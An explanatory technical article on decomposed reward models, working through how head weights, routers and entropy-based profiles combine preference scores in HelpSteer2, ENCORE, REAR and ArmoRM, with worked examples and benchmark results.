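# How decomposed reward models weight several preference dimensions at inference time

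## Reward models, heads and head weights

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's answer to predict how much people would prefer it. Developers train these models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, while a decomposed reward model scores several aspects of preference, such as clarity and safety, and combines the scores in a weighted sum. The weights can change between prompts or users without retraining. Researchers often plot these weights and interpret them as showing how much each aspect matters to a user or in a dataset. How far that interpretation holds depends on how the scores and weights are defined and on the simple arithmetic that combines them.

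### From comparisons to scores

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two answers to it, and a label for the answer that a person (or another model standing in for one) preferred. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, explain that comparisons are more practical to collect because writing an ideal answer is slow and mentally demanding, and users are better at choosing between two answers than at composing one. The labels are noisy, though. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, put typical agreement between human annotators at about 65% and attribute much of the disagreement to context missing from the prompt, such as the reader's level of education.

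To get from such labels to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a positive strength p, and that item A beats item B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the usual rewriting. If the strength is e^r, where r is the score, the formula becomes

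P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 4 to 98%. Training lowers the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 and 2.13 if the rejected answer leads by the same amount.

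The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It also notes that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. A score of 7 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

Reward models have two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model in training (the "policy") generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation updates the policy to raise its expected score, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N answers without further training, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note in *RewardBench 2* that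 developers also use reward models to filter training data. Sun and van der Schaar observe that the order of the scores matters more than their absolute values for best-of-N. Doubling every score, for example, leaves the same answer on top. The size of the scores does matter in policy training, because doubling them would halve the relative strength of the penalty.

### Heads and their weights

Most reward models are language models with a new final layer, called the head. The backbone, meaning everything below the head, turns a prompt x and an answer y into a vector of features φ(x, y). This vector has 2,048 entries for the open model Gemma-2B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. The head multiplies each feature by a learned number and adds up the results to get the reward r = w · φ(x, y), where w is the vector of learned numbers.

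*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats w as a direction in feature space. Subtracting the rejected answer's features from the preferred answer's gives a vector that points from the rejected answer to the preferred one. If the angle between this vector and w is less than 90 degrees, the head ranks the pair correctly by giving the preferred answer the higher score. On this view, a preference is a direction, and two preferences are similar when their directions are close.

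An ordinary reward model has only one such direction for all its users, and Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove that a single reward function retains an irreducible error when subgroups of people have different preferences. A decomposed reward model puts K heads on the same backbone, with scores r_1 to r_K, and combines them:

R = a_1 r_1 + a_2 r_2 + … + a_K r_K = Σ a_k r_k

The number a_k is the head weight of head k, and the full list of head weights for one prompt, user or dataset is the weight profile. Because the heads here are linear, their weighted sum is also a linear head, with direction Σ a_k w_k. For any one fixed profile, a decomposed model can therefore express only what an ordinary reward model on the same backbone could. Decomposition makes it possible to change the direction by changing only K numbers, leaving the backbone's billions of parameters as they were.

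A developer can set the head weights in advance, by hand or by a formula, and apply them to every prompt. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue that this is too rigid, because safety needs a large weight when a prompt could easily draw an unsafe answer but hardly matters when the prompt asks for help with a maths problem. They instead compute the weights with a router (they call it a gating layer), a small network that takes the prompt's features and outputs one weight per head. If the prompt is the router's only input, two users who type the same words get the same weights.

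The last way to set the weights is with an adaptation set, a few labelled comparisons from a new user or task. Luo and colleagues measure each head's log loss on that set, which can be as small as five comparisons, and give more weight to the heads with lower loss. Routers and adaptation sets both set the weights at inference time. All three methods use the same weights for both answers in a comparison, so any constant added to one head's scores cancels out.

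### Weight and contribution

Suppose three heads score clarity, humour and safety from 0 to 5, and a user asks how to unblock a drain. Answer A is a serious numbered list with a full warning about mixing chemicals. Answer B gives the same advice with jokes, but it is slightly harder to follow and its warning is less thorough.

| | Clarity | Humour | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of answer A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
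| Score of answer B | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Weights, sober profile | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Weights, playful profile | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

With the sober profile, A gets 2.4 + 0.1 + 1.5 = 4.0 and B gets 1.8 + 0.5 + 1.2 = 3.5. A wins, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 62% probability that the user prefers it. With the playful profile and the same head scores, A gets 2.4 and B gets 4.4, so B wins, with an 88% probability that the user prefers it.

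Humour can still affect the decision under the sober profile, despite its low weight. A head's margin is its score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one, and its contribution to the decision is its weight times its margin. For a user who prefers A, the margins are +1 for clarity, −4 for humour and +1 for safety, which give contributions of +0.6, −0.4 and +0.3 and a total lead of 0.5. Humour has a third of the weight of safety but moves the total further, because the two answers differ so much in humour. Conversely, a head with a weight of 0.9 contributes nothing when it gives both answers the same score.

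A head's weight is the effect of a one-point difference on that head, and its contribution is the effect of the actual difference. Wang and colleagues illustrate what an interpretable reward model could offer with a high score that is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. Those percentages are shares of contribution, so calculating them requires the head scores as well as the weights.

Another difficulty is that weights depend on the units of the scores. Multiplying all the humour scores by ten, so that A gets 10 and B gets 50, and dividing the humour weight by ten leaves every product of weight and score unchanged, and therefore every decision. But the playful profile changes from 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 to 0.2, 0.06, 0.2, or about 0.43, 0.13, 0.43 after rescaling the weights to sum to 1. This rescaling multiplies all totals by the same factor, so it cannot change which answer wins. Humour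 now has the smallest weight instead of the largest, although it still decides the comparison in favour of B.

Weight profiles are comparable only if the heads' scores have a similar spread. One way to ensure this is to divide each head's scores by their standard deviation over a reference set of answers. Using the same rating scale for every head is not enough. If nearly all answers get 4 or 5 for safety but anywhere from 0 to 5 for humour, equal weights will give humour much more influence over which answer scores highest.

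### Concentrated and spread profiles

A profile is concentrated if most of its weight is on few heads and spread if many heads share it. The usual way to put a number on this is entropy. For non-negative weights that sum to 1,

H = −Σ a_k ln a_k

where a head with zero weight adds nothing. H is 0 when one head has all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when K heads share the weight equally. Since few people have a feeling for logarithmic units, it helps to take the exponential, e^H, which is the effective number of heads. It equals 1 in the first case and K in the second. Ecologists count the effective number of species in a habitat in the same way.

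| Weights of four heads | Entropy H | Effective number of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.2 |

In the third row, the effective number is higher than for two heads with half the weight each, even though one head has 70% of the weight. This is because small weights add up, especially when there are many heads. If one of 100 heads has half of the weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, the effective number is about 20, even though the largest weight is 99 times each of the others. A plot of the profile would show this imbalance at once, so it is worth looking at the largest weight as well as the effective number.

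The effective number also doesn't depend on which heads have the weight. The sober and playful profiles have effective numbers of 2.5 and 2.6 but lead to opposite choices. Duplicate heads distort the count too. Replacing the clarity head in the sober profile with two identical copies, weighted 0.3 each, raises the effective number from 2.5 to 3.7 without changing any score. Real heads are seldom exact copies, but heads for related qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, can be nearly identical, so a profile spread over them may reflect one preference under several names.

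The measure treats the weights as shares of a whole, so they must be non-negative. Weights of 1.5 and −0.5 sum to 1 but are not shares, and the logarithm of a negative number is not a real number. Dropping the signs and rescaling gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and an effective number of about 1.8, but this hides that the second head counts against an answer.

The router of Wang and colleagues avoids the problem with a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares summing to 1. The adaptation formula of Luo and colleagues has the same form. Allowing only positive weights makes a model somewhat less expressive. If a user dislikes jokes, the model can bring the humour weight close to zero, but it cannot penalise jokes unless another head happens to give them lower scores.

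### Two benchmarks

Much of the evidence on these systems comes from two collections of preference pairs. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) has four main sections: chat (358 pairs), hard chat with trick questions and subtly wrong answers (456), safety (740) and reasoning, which is mostly code (1,431). A reward model gets a pair right when it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, so guessing gives 50%. High scores on RewardBench are less impressive than they were in 2024, because Malik and colleagues found that leading models scored 20 or more points lower on its successor.

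The Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) dataset from Pitis and colleagues comes closer to the drain example. Each item has a prompt, two answers, and two criteria that favor opposite answers. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer should win if the criterion is verified nutritional and historical facts, and the second if it is the economic impact on the food industry. A reward model that ignores the criterion ranks the answers the same way both times, so it gets one of the two wrong. GPT-4 Turbo was right 50% of the time without the criterion and 90% with it.

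The training set has 10,167 paired samples and the test set has 1,000. GPT-4 Turbo generated and labelled the data, and in small blind checks people agreed with its labels at least 95% of the time. Pitis and colleagues acknowledged that generating the data this way makes the preferences rather easy to judge once the criterion is known. Real users are likely to be less consistent.

Accuracy on pairs like these is also an imperfect guide to how useful a reward model will be. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how several benchmarks rank reward models with how the same models rank when used to pick the best of N answers. Its own benchmark had the highest rank correlation, at 0.26, compared with 0.09 for two other personalised test sets.

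## Weights set by hand or by formula: HelpSteer2, ENCORE and REAR

A developer can use the same weights for every prompt and user, and either find them by trial and error on a benchmark or compute them from the training data. The developer can also leave one weight for whoever runs the model to choose at inference time.

### HelpSteer2: five ratings and a searched profile

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset, released by NVIDIA, of 10,681 prompts with two answers each. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness (overall usefulness), correctness (accurate, with nothing important missing), coherence (clear and consistent), complexity (how advanced the language is) and verbosity (how long-winded the answer is relative to what the prompt asked). The researchers then put five heads on a language model and trained each to predict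 the ratings for one attribute.

NVIDIA's model cards for the two reward models trained on this data, *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM* and the larger *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, each give a different set of recommended weights for the five heads.

| Attribute | Weight, 70B model | Weight, 340B model | Standard deviation of human ratings | 70B weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
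| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.76 | −0.30 |

As the last column shows, the raw weights are a poor guide to how much each attribute affects the total. Correctness has less than twice the weight of coherence, but a typical difference in correctness changes the total about three and a half times as much as a typical difference in coherence, because nearly all answers in the dataset are coherent.

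The minus sign on verbosity means that if two answers are equal on the other four attributes, the wordier one gets the lower reward. An example from the instructions to the raters shows the effect. The prompt quotes a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. Answer A is "No". Answer B is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." With the raters' scores standing in for the heads' and the weights of the 70B model, the sums are:

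| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | |
| Ratings of B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | |
| A, weighted | 2.60 | 3.20 | 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 7.60 |
| B, weighted | 1.95 | 3.20 | 1.80 | 0.55 | −0.80 | 6.70 |

A wins by 0.9. Verbosity contributes the most to A's lead (0.8, against 0.65 for helpfulness), even though its weight is the smallest in absolute value. Correctness has the largest weight but contributes nothing because both answers are correct.

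Wang, Dong and colleagues chose the weights through "a search for optimal weights" on RewardBench. They then reported the models' accuracy on the same benchmark, 88.8% for the smaller model and 92.0% for the larger. Because the weights were fitted to the test data, the scores are somewhat inflated, though five weights leave little room for overfitting to 2,985 pairs.

The search picks the weights that best reproduce RewardBench's labels, so they may not reflect what the raters valued. Verbosity got a clearly negative weight, although it had almost no correlation with helpfulness in the raters' own scores (0.06). Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so a search can move weight from one to the other with little loss of accuracy. That may be why the helpfulness weight is 0.65 in the smaller model and 0.30 in the larger one, although both learned from the same ratings. The lower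 weight doesn't show that the larger model rewards helpful responses less.

When the same team trained chat models with the 70B reward model, it used a "goodness score" that kept the weights for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and dropped the other two. As a result, long answers no longer lost points for length.

The extra heads may not have made the reward more accurate. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone, both starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The helpfulness-only model scored slightly higher on RewardBench, 93.0% against 92.4%, and was behind only on the hard chat section. However, the five heads describe each answer by attribute, which a single score can't do.

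### ENCORE: less weight for heads with high-entropy ratings

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ENCORE* that searching for weights on a benchmark risks leaking test data into the model, so they use a formula instead. Each head scores one safety rule, such as "Prevention of Discrimination". They picked ten rules from a pool of 100 with help from GPT-4. To train the heads, they had Llama3-70B-Instruct rate both answers in about 70,000 preference pairs on each rule.

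The ratings also determine the weights. For each rule, Li and colleagues take the share of answers that received each rating and compute the entropy H_k of that distribution. The weight is

a_k = e^(−H_k/τ) / Σ_j e^(−H_j/τ)

where τ is a temperature, 2 by default. A rule whose ratings pile up on one value has low entropy and gets more weight, and a rule whose ratings spread evenly over the scale gets less. A very high temperature makes all weights equal, while one close to zero gives nearly everything to the rule with the lowest entropy.

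H_k measures how one head's ratings spread over the rating scale across thousands of answers, whereas the entropy behind the effective number of heads measures how the weight spreads over the heads. If all ten rules had the same rating entropy, whether high or low, ENCORE would give each a weight of 0.1, and the effective number of heads would be ten.

The default temperature also keeps the weights close to uniform. If the rater uses five rating levels, H_k lies between 0 and ln 5, so the largest weight is at most √5 (about 2.2) times the smallest. With ten heads, the effective number is then at least about 9.2, or about 8.5 if the rater uses ten levels.

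#### Does high entropy mean a useless head?

Li and colleagues support the formula with a theorem about what would happen if Bradley-Terry training chose the weights. If m_k is head k's margin on a pair and P is the probability that the weighted model gives to the person's actual choice, the slope of the log loss with respect to a_k is −(1 − P) m_k. A training step therefore raises a_k if the head favoured the preferred answer and lowers it if the head favoured the rejected one. The step is larger when P is low. If a head's margins average zero and are unrelated to where the model goes wrong, the steps cancel, and a weight that starts near zero stays there.

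This argument is convincing for a head that guesses. The starting point matters less than the theorem suggests, because the loss is convex in the weights and training would shrink a large weight on pure noise. The step from guessing to entropy is weak. The theorem calls a rule "maximally entropic" if it does not rate correct answers higher than incorrect ones, which is a condition on margins, but the entropy H_k is computed from all the ratings pooled, regardless of which answer people preferred.

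The most accurate head can have the highest entropy. On a two-point scale, a perfect head gives 1 to every preferred answer and 0 to every rejected one. Half its ratings are 1 and half are 0, so its entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, the highest possible. A head that gives 1 to a random 95% of answers and 0 to the rest is useless, but ENCORE would give it more weight than the perfect head because its entropy is only 0.20.

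The theorem also assumes that a head's margins are unrelated to the errors of the other heads. HelpSteer2's verbosity head shows how this assumption could fail. A head that barely predicts quality by itself may still be worth weighting because it corrects a bias in the others, and that weight may be negative, which ENCORE's formula does not allow.

The case for the formula is therefore mostly empirical. Li and colleagues measured each rule's accuracy, meaning how often its ratings picked the answer that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one safety dataset, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined. These correlations are strong, but they come from only ten rules. A plausible explanation is that few answers break any given safety rule, so a low-entropy rule is one whose few bad ratings mark clear violations. I would not expect the same pattern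 for an attribute such as humour, because good answers vary a lot in how funny they are.

#### Results on RewardBench's safety section

Li and colleagues compared ENCORE with other ways of weighting the same heads. These included random weights, averaged over three draws, and a router, which is a small network like that of Wang, Xiong and colleagues.

| Weights | Accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B backbone | Accuracy, Llama-3-8B backbone |
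|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Random | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| Router | 86.0% | not reported |
| ENCORE | 88.5% | 83.1% |

ENCORE scored highest on both backbones, but the results favour it only modestly. On the first backbone, it judged about 22 more of the 740 pairs correctly than uniform weights did. Most of that gain came from one of the five tasks, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. On the second, random weights beat uniform ones by almost three points, so a gap of this size can arise even when the weights are chosen at random.

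They also do not show why it works. Heads with low-entropy ratings tend to have scores with a narrow spread, and a larger weight partly compensates for that. Dividing each head's scores by their standard deviation would have a similar effect, but the main comparison does not include it.

### REAR: one coefficient on a stated preference

*REAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), short for "realignment reward", gets both parts of its reward from the language model that writes the answers, so it needs no trained heads. One part measures how well an answer fits the question, and the other measures how well it fits a preference the user has stated in words, such as a dislike of games.

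A language model assigns a probability to any answer, and the logarithm of that probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens (words or pieces of words). Let L_0 be the log-probability of an answer when the model sees only the question, and L_p the log-probability when it also sees the preference. Zhang and colleagues rank answers by

S = L_0 + λ (L_p − L_0)

The first term is the question part. The bracket is the preference part, and it is positive if conditioning on the preference made the answer more likely. In the head-weight notation, a_1 = 1 and a_2 = λ. S takes little compute because the model produces L_p while it generates the answer and needs only one more pass over the finished text to get L_0.

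The justification comes from reinforcement learning. If a model maximises a reward plus a bonus for varied output, its log-probabilities equal the reward up to a scale factor and terms that do not affect the ranking of answers. Zhang and colleagues assume that a trained chat model maximises such an objective both with and without the preference text. They define the preference reward as the difference between the two rewards, divided by a constant α, the model's built-in weight on preferences. The decomposition is therefore true by definition, and λ is the new weight as a multiple of α. Experiments must test whether the difference isolates the preference.

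#### What changing λ does

At λ = 0 the score ignores the preference. At λ = 1 it equals L_p, the model's ordinary log-probability for the answer. Higher values exaggerate whatever difference the preference text made. Suppose a user who dislikes games asks for enjoyable ways to study maths, and the model writes two answers:

| | L_0 | L_p | S at λ = 1 | S at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn it into a game | −40 | −43 | −43 | −100 |
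| Study with friends | −46 | −44 | −44 | −6 |

The preference text makes the first answer less likely and the second more likely, but the first still ranks higher at λ = 1. The ranking reverses once λ passes 1.2.

L_0 can differ between answers far more than the bracket does, so the default of 20 does not make the preference matter 20 times as much as the question. The same score can be written as 20 L_p − 19 L_0, which changes the weights from 1 and 20 to −19 and 20 without changing any decision. A profile therefore depends on how a designer divides the reward, as well as on the units of the scores.

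#### Main results

Zhang and colleagues tested REAR with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They used REAR to pick the best of 16 answers and to guide a tree search that scores partial answers line by line and continues the promising ones. In one baseline, the same model judged its own 16 answers. Most of the tests come from PrefEval, a benchmark of conversations in which the user reveals a preference before asking a question.

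| Test | One answer, no selection | Best of 16, model as judge | Best of 16, REAR | Tree search, REAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval, stated preference | 67.0 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| PrefEval, implied preference, multiple choice | 71.5 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| PrefEval, implied preference, written answer | 12.0 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| Multifaceted Bench, custom criteria | 75.3 | 76.1 | 76.3 | 76.8 |

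The gains are clear on PrefEval and small on Multifaceted Bench. They carried over to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with λ still at 20, where tree search raised the stated-preference score from 74.6 to 86.4. When Zhang and colleagues put five unrelated turns of conversation between the preference and the question, the Qwen model's score without selection fell from 67.0 to 13.3, and REAR with tree search raised it only to 33.4. Picking the best of 16 answers with REAR took 14 times as long as writing one answer, and tree search took 48 times as long.

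As λ rose, an AI judge scored answers higher on following the preference but lower on helpfulness. On the stated-preference test, best-of-16 scores were 71.9 at λ = 3, 74.1 at λ = 20 and 71.4 at λ = 50. But in a role-playing test, tree search did best at λ = 1, where REAR adds no extra weight to the preference.

The preference part was tested on maths problems to see whether it responds to the meaning of the text. With an instruction to work rigorously and double-check, picking the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 74.6% to 82.6%. A shorter instruction to solve the problem step by step gave 81.8%, and telling the model it was a creative fiction writer gave 74.8%, almost no gain. The preference part therefore seems to depend on relevant content, at least in this test.

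### What a fixed profile records

HelpSteer2 has four positive weights and one negative weight, which are the same for every user. NVIDIA chose them by searching for the combination that scored best on RewardBench. ENCORE's ten weights are similar in size, and they would change if Li and colleagues used another model to rate the answers, even if nobody's preferences had changed. In REAR, the preference text expresses the user's taste, and two users with opposite tastes would share the default λ = 20.

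A fixed profile is evidence about an individual's preferences only if someone sets it for that person. Suppose a user who likes full sentences changes HelpSteer2's verbosity weight from −0.4 to +0.4. In the pop song example, answer B now scores 8.3 and beats the bare "No", which stays at 7.6. The new weight reflects this user's choice, but it applies equally to a yes-or-no question and a request for a long essay, which is a reason to let the weights vary with the prompt.

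## Weights computed from the prompt: ArmoRM

ArmoRM, short for "Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model", computes a new weight profile for every prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues released it in May 2024, when it had the top score on RewardBench. Researchers still study it. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), for example, compares social bias in five reward models, including ArmoRM. ArmoRM has 19 heads with names such as "honesty" and "code readability", which makes it a strong test of whether a weight profile can be read as a list of what matters for a prompt.

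### Nineteen heads fitted to ratings

ArmoRM's heads learn from absolute ratings, in which a rater scores one answer at a time. Wang and colleagues point out that turning ratings into comparisons loses information, because a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. They took their ratings from eight public datasets.

| Dataset | Rated examples | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
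| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | is safe |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | complexity, style, explanation, instruction following and readability of code |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | AI judge's score |

The eighth dataset, with 2,400 maths examples, has no head of its own and adds ratings to UltraFeedback's instruction-following head.

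The backbone is a Llama-3 8B model that had already been through Bradley-Terry training as an ordinary reward model. Wang and colleagues froze it and replaced its single head with 19 new ones. Each new head k has a direction w_k that minimises the average of

(w_k · φ(x, y) − rating)²

over the answers that have a rating for that head. Because the backbone is frozen, the heads have no trainable parts in common. They are 19 separate linear regressions on the same features, and an ordinary processor can solve them without a graphics card.

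The datasets use different scales, so Wang and colleagues mapped every rating to the range from 0 to 1. The heads therefore share a scale, but their ratings are spread differently across it. Safety ratings, for instance, are all either 0 or 1, while coherence ratings tend to bunch near 1.

Some of the heads have overlapping names. Two score helpfulness, and Wang and colleagues kept them separate because 200 people in the United States rated one dataset and GPT-4 rated the other, with different instructions. Finding how much weight ArmoRM puts on helpfulness means adding the weights of at least these two heads, and four more heads score overall quality in some form.

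### How the router learns its weights

The router is a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. Its input is the backbone's feature vector at the last token of the prompt, which the backbone already computes when scoring the answer. A final softmax turns the output into 19 weights.

Wang and colleagues trained the router on about a million preference pairs from ten datasets, with the backbone and the heads frozen. Training took less than ten minutes on one GPU. The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry log loss, with the difference between the two total rewards multiplied by an extra parameter, β. The head scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, so the totals for two answers may differ by only 0.02. That difference alone would give the higher-scoring answer a 50.5% probability of being preferred, but β, which starts at 100, scales the difference to 2 and raises the probability to 88%.

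The router's purpose is to match the safety weight to the riskiness of the prompt. But the loss depends only on whether the total favours the preferred answer, so the names play no part in training. To see what does, let z_k be the router's output for head k before the softmax, m_k the head's margin on a pair, and M = Σ a_j m_j the total margin. If P is the probability the model gave to the actual choice, the slope of the loss is

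∂loss/∂z_k = −β (1 − P) a_k (m_k − M)

Training therefore pushes a head's weight up when its margin is above the weighted average of all the margins, and down when it is below. A head that scores the right answer higher can still lose weight if other heads have larger margins. This favours heads with widely spread scores as well as accurate ones. The paper does not report average weights for different types of prompt, so it does not show whether safety gets more weight on risky prompts.

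### The verbosity correction

Most of the heads give higher scores to wordier answers, so any sum with positive weights would favour length. HelpSteer2's developers dealt with this by giving verbosity a negative weight, but a softmax cannot produce one. Wang and colleagues instead subtract a multiple of the verbosity score r_v from each head's score:

r_k′ = r_k − λ_k r_v

They choose λ_k so that the corrected score has zero Spearman correlation with verbosity over the UltraFeedback data. Spearman's correlation compares ranks, so there is no simple formula for λ_k. With the ordinary Pearson correlation, λ_k would be Cov(r_k, r_v) / Var(r_v), the slope of the line that best predicts head k's score from verbosity.

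The router's weights apply to the corrected scores, so the total is

R = Σ a_k (r_k − λ_k r_v) = Σ a_k r_k − (Σ a_k λ_k) r_v

Every head except verbosity keeps its router weight. The net weight on verbosity is

a_v − Σ a_k λ_k

which is negative whenever the sum is larger than a_v, even though every router weight is positive. Here is a made-up case with three heads and two prompts, which leaves the verbosity score itself uncorrected.

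| | Helpfulness | Safety | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Router weights, history question | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Net weights, history question | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.23 |
| Router weights, risky question | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Net weights, risky question | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 |

For the history question, the net weight on verbosity is 0.2 − (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1) = −0.23. The router gives verbosity a weight of 0.2 on both prompts, but the model penalises verbosity on the history question and slightly rewards it on the other prompt.

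Using the net weights instead of the router weights alone can change which answer wins. Suppose a short answer to the history question scores 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for verbosity, and a long one scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. With the router weights alone, the long answer wins by 0.81 to 0.64, but with the net weights, the short one wins by 0.51 to 0.47.

The router's weights therefore differ from the net weights. The router gives verbosity the same weight on both prompts, and the effective number of heads is 2.2 for both. A bar chart of the net weights would need bars below zero, and the effective number of heads does not apply when a weight is negative.

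ArmoRM's documentation page, by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, lists the three largest net weights by magnitude for a prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful". They are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for UltraFeedback's instruction following. Since the router cannot output a negative number, the correction must have lowered the verbosity weight by at least 0.109.

Longer answers are sometimes more helpful because they contain more, and setting the correlation with length to zero removes that part of the helpfulness score along with the bias. The correlation is zero only on average over UltraFeedback, so the corrected scores may still rise or fall with length on other kinds of prompt.

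### A direction that changes with the prompt

A linear reward model with fixed weights has a single reward direction in feature space, from which researchers can learn a lot about the model. Nadaf's *reward-lens* (2026) presents a software library based on this idea. One of its tools projects activations from the backbone's intermediate layers onto the reward direction to find the depth at which the preferred answer starts to score higher than the rejected one.

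ArmoRM does not fit this approach because its direction is the sum of the heads' directions, each multiplied by its net weight, and those weights change with every prompt. Nadaf warns that any single direction would be misleading. For analyses that need one, the library averages the 19 heads' directions, which gives each head a fixed weight of 1/19 and leaves out the router and the verbosity correction. Nadaf's figures from this method therefore describe the average of the heads rather than the reward ArmoRM gives.

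The router has no influence on ArmoRM's average direction, so it can't explain the variation in one of Nadaf's results. In Skywork-Reward, an ordinary reward model with one head, the preferred answer's lead reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers, with little variation between pairs. With ArmoRM's average direction, this happened between 64% and 78% of the way through, and the standard deviation was two to four times as large on most of the test categories. Nadaf attributes the pattern to ArmoRM's multi-objective design and says a prompt-dependent router would produce it. The variation must instead come from another source, such as the mixture of heads in the average or the backbone itself.

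### How much the router adds

The table shows RewardBench scores from 2024, in per cent. The overall score then included a fifth section of older test sets, at half weight, so the 340B HelpSteer2 model has 89.3 here and 92.0 on the four main sections.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 340B | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 67.4 |
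| ArmoRM with router, 8B | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| ArmoRM with fixed weights, 8B | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 75.3 |
| Bradley-Terry model, 8B | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |

ArmoRM scored nearly as high as a model more than 40 times its size. The Bradley-Terry model in the last row is ArmoRM's backbone with its original head, so the new heads and the router together added 5.4 points.

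The third row separates the two. Wang and colleagues learned a single set of 19 weights for all prompts and kept everything else the same, including the verbosity correction. These fixed weights scored 1.3 points higher than the original head, and the router added another 4.1 points. With fixed weights, ArmoRM is in effect an ordinary reward model, so it makes sense that it performs much like one.

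Roughly four fifths of the router's gain in overall score came from hard chat, where it ranked about 66 more of the 456 pairs correctly. Safety, the example that motivated the router, improved by only 2 points, and ordinary chat fell by 2.5 points.

The gain on safety may be small because a fixed profile can give safety a large weight on every prompt without doing much harm on maths, if two answers to a maths problem get about the same safety score. A router is more useful when a head scores the wrong answer well above the right one on some prompts and well below it on others, as may happen with trick questions.

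This is good evidence that weights which change with the prompt make the model more accurate, but much weaker evidence that they change for the reasons the dimensions' names suggest. The router has about 6.3 million parameters, compared with 19 for the fixed profile, and it can use them to exploit any pattern in the heads' scores. Testing a router over 19 unnamed directions in the same feature space would help, because if it did as well, the gain would have little to do with the names.

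### Do the names describe the heads?

The synonyms example is a reason for doubt, because the largest weight was on code complexity even though the prompt had nothing to do with code. The code heads were trained only on answers to programming questions, but a linear head gives a score to any answer. Nobody has checked what that score measures outside programming. The router can still use the score if it happens to separate better answers from worse ones.

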